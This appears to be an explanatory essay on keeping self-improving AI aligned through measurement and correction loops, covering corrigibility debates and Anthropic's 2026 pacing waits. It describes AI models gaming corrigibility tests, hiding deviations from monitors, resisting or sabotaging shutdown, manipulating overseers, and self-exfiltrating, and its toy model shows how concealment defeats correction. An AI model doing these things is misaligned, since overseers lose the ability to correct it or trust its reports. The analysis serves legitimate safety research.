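Millidge compares the problem to sending a spacecraft to Mars. Engineers who could choose only the launch angle would miss by millions of kilometres, because turbulence and uneven thrust would shift the path slightly at the start. Real spacecraft arrive because they measure and correct their course on the way, so nobody has to predict the disturbances. Similarly, developers could start with a model whose values are roughly right, then measure and correct its deviations after each round of self-improvement.

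His proposal has four requirements:

- The sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools that read a model's internal activity, must cover most of the ways its values could shift.
- The actuators, such as fine-tuning or direct edits to the model, must be able to correct those shifts. Developers need not know their exact effect, but a dial marked "left" must not turn the model right.
- Developers must define a target and be able to compute a model's distance from it.
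- Corrections must arrive quickly compared with the pace of self-improvement, since long delays can destabilise a loop. A rocket keeps moving while engineers think, but developers can pause between rounds until they have finished testing and correcting the model.

In the simple model, suppose a round multiplies the deviation x by g and adds a bias b, and developers then remove a fraction K of the result before the next round:

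$$x(t+1)=(1-K)\,\bigl[g\,x(t)+b\bigr].$$

With K = 0.8, the loop is stable for any g from 0 up to 5. This supports Millidge's claim that a controller can work with only a rough model of the process. But the correction must have the right sign, as Ziegler and colleagues found when a bug reversed theirs.

### The basin of attraction

Millidge recommends starting with a corrigible model, one disposed to accept correction. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier claimed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, a large set of starting points from which a system moves toward the same state.

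Christiano contrasts an ordinary agent, which builds successors that share its own preferences, with a corrigible agent, which tries to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. If the ordinary agent has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, "we might expect that distortion to persist" (quoted in Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*). The distortion passes to each successor unchanged, which is a loop gain of one, and any copying errors would accumulate. The corrigible agent may not know the overseer's preferences exactly, but it knows that the overseer would want its approximation improved. Max Harms makes the related claim that an almost corrigible AI whose only goal is corrigibility will help its creators make it more corrigible.

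Millidge and Christiano make different claims about stability. Millidge argues that outside correction can keep a model near the target even if self-improvement alone would amplify its errors. In the formula, g may exceed one as long as (1−K)g does not. Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible model will produce successors that are at least as corrigible and closer to the overseer's preferences. The model itself then supplies part of the correction, and g is below one throughout the basin.

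Some critics doubt that the basin exists because it must be stable in every direction a model could change. If there were 1,000 independent directions, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be only about 37 percent. Defenders reply that the directions are not independent, since a single disposition to seek correction could stabilise them all. In the matrix model, one unstable direction is enough to make the whole process unstable, but the matrix model cannot show whether real AI models have a disposition to seek correction that would stabilise every direction.

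### A target that nobody can write down

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that researchers have only "a very vague concept of what our set-point should be" and cannot reliably measure a model's distance from it. If they could, the reader argued, they could train the weights directly toward the target and would not need control theory.

The second point is weaker than the first. Training one model to the target does not prevent the next round from moving its successor away from it, so developers would have to keep measuring and correcting. The missing target is a more serious problem.

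Corrigibility is meant to simplify the alignment target, since a model could accept correction without knowing everything that people value. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong argues that, except in a few simple cases, strong corrigibility still requires working out human values. For example, an AI explaining a medical choice must emphasise some facts over others. To distinguish fair emphasis from manipulation, it needs some idea of what the patient cares about.

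The toy model supports part of this objection, since strengthening an anchor does not fix a wrong setpoint. The experiments do not show how far off a setpoint for human values would be, because they used targets people could already specify, such as known answers or recorded preferences.

### Measurements that the model can influence

A capable model might mislead its evaluators by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, writes, "It's not hard to pass corrigibility tests if you know you're being tested." *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that an AI has an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage shutdown requests because it cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down.

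The overseer is another weak point. Gillen notes that in Harms's proposal the AI and a person design the next version together, so the AI may benefit from letting the person make certain mistakes. Harms hopes to prevent this by giving the AI a strict preference against manipulating people.

Millidge argues that a mostly aligned model would want to stay aligned, so it should accept a pause or at least not strongly resist one. *Corrigibility Transformation* looks for goals that remove the incentive to interfere, so that developers do not have to anticipate every way a model might do so. Goals that cover only the next step often have this property but reduce performance, and the paper seeks a method that avoids this reduction.

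A small change to the toy model shows when Millidge's answer would hold. If the model hides a share h of its deviation, developers correct only the visible part, and the loop gain becomes

$$\bigl[1-K(1-h)\bigr]\,g.$$

With g = 1.1 and K = 0.5, the loop stays stable until the model hides about 82 percent of its deviation. Suppose that more misaligned models hide more, so that h equals x on a scale where 1 means complete misalignment. A deviation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.65 in the next round, but a deviation of 0.9 grows to 0.94. The edge of the loop's basin of attraction is at 0.82. If g rises to 1.5, the edge moves down to 0.33, so a model has to start much closer to the target for the loop to correct it.

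In this simplified picture, Millidge's view is correct for models that start inside the basin, and Gillen's for those that start outside it. The experiments give only indirect evidence about where real models would start. Chen and Pan's image generator learned to get higher scores from its graders without matching the prompts better, so training can make a measurement unreliable even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. None of the training loops discussed earlier tested a model that deliberately hid its values over many rounds.

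### Problems that appear only later

Linear control methods work best close to a good state. Millidge accepts this but argues that control can keep a system in the region where these methods work. Another reader replied that self-improvement happens in jumps, and that new capabilities may appear at thresholds that earlier trends would not predict.

Gillen illustrates a similar worry with a cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They find and fix leaks until the ship passes every test, but it must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI might face a comparable challenge after it has helped with ten large research projects, modified itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen expects testing to "quickly resolve all the detectable problems and then run out of fuel". Training against a visible fault might remove its cause, or it might only teach the model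 to pass the test, which would hide the evidence of the fault.

Gillen thinks this approach to corrigibility will almost certainly fail. He bases this estimate on imagining design faults that would pass every available test, and he admits that this method could exaggerate the risk by including implausible faults.

One proposed remedy is to let the AI change slowly, testing and correcting it while it helps with research. Gillen doubts that the tests would reveal enough. A commenter asked whether the AI could notice a change in itself and report it while it still wanted help. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but expected many changes to be too fast, as when a person suddenly recognises a habit they no longer endorse. The commenter pointed out that people often lose religious faith in stages, and Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy.

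Shao and colleagues saw a gradual decline in safe responses during self-play and a sudden collapse in their customer service agent. Frequent checks would help more with gradual changes than with sudden ones. Neither experiment tested whether an AI would change its goals after reflecting on them.

Another reader thought Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists. In this reader's account, they expect the first model to have the wrong goals already and to cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise, which concerns them more than a small error growing from one model to the next. The reader did not share this expectation, but if it were correct, behavioural tests might show no deviation to correct until the model became capable enough to resist.

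### Failures that cannot be undone

A loop that is stable in the long run can still go badly wrong along the way. One commenter compares this to engineers reprogramming a distant space probe by radio. They can correct many software mistakes, but if they accidentally upload instructions that disable the receiver, the probe can't receive any further corrections.

If a loop has a gain of 0.8 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per round, it typically stays within about 0.08 of its target. If a deviation of 0.25 were irreversible, the chance of reaching it in 100 rounds could be as high as 13 percent. Stronger correction that reduced the gain to 0.4 would lower this to at most about 0.02 percent.

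Millidge acknowledges that some errors are too large to correct, such as launching a rocket straight down. For smaller errors, developers have an advantage over rocket engineers because they can save a model's weights and restore them later. But restoring old weights would not undo what the model had already done, such as copying itself to outside computers or persuading its overseers to remove a safeguard. The training experiments do not address this objection, because the researchers could stop and restart every run.

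### Models that align their successors with themselves

One reader warned that if each AI aligns its successor only with itself, the successors' values could drift away from those of people and of every earlier AI. The linear model supports this concern, since anchoring each model to the previous one only slows the drift.

Suppose each model copies its predecessor's values with a random error of 0.02. After 25 rounds, the typical deviation is 0.10. If developers instead compare every model with a fixed human reference and remove half of its deviation, the typical deviation settles at about 0.012.

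The experiments on reference policies and seed data support using a fixed human reference, but most lasted only a few rounds and measured preferences or accuracy. They also depended on human judgement or stored data being good enough to evaluate the new model's behaviour, which becomes harder to guarantee as models become more capable than their judges.

The same reader suggested reminding each AI that its successor will face the same choice. An AI that wants its successor to stay loyal to it would then have a reason to stay loyal to people, because similar reasoning would determine both decisions. The reader gave this about a 3 percent chance of working where other methods fail, but thought it worth trying because it would take little effort.

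### Anthropic's waiting period

Developers have begun experimenting with delays between rounds. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he announced a trial in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before letting it contribute to capabilities research (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The restriction does not cover safety and security work, according to Parekh (*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

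Amodei proposes a longer, legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. It will extend this delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

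The six-week delay is closer to Millidge's proposal than the 14-day wait, because its end depends partly on the results of the work. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed date, and researchers can keep using older models to develop the next one during it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the longer delay just fell at a natural point in Anthropic's training cycle. Even if it did, it could be part of a feedback loop if Anthropic used the time to find and correct problems.

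Forecasters expect the wait to slow progress modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that applying the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland favours a longer wait but sees value in practising the method.

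Häggström calculates that even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. He wants Anthropic to stop developing such systems altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Fourteen days is long enough for many kinds of measurement. Detecting a two-point fall in acceptable replies takes 3,800 judgments, which twenty reviewers could finish in about ten hours if each judged 20 replies an hour. Automated tests could look for rarer failures. With 100,000 independent trials a day for all fourteen days, they would have a 75 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, but only a 13 percent chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure.

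Developers cannot directly measure during the wait how the new model would affect its successors, because they cannot yet use it in the work that would reveal this. In the toy model, they could estimate the current deviation x but not the factor g by which the next round would multiply it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models, has found that they are improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but this measures the speed of progress, not the direction in which values are moving. Two weeks of tests would also miss problems that emerge only after months of research, and might miss problems that a model deliberately hides.

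A wait would also work as feedback only if some test results triggered retraining or kept the model out of capabilities research after day 14. Amodei's proposed legislation would give the government a related power to block the training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over when to use it, because the science of assessing such risks is still immature.
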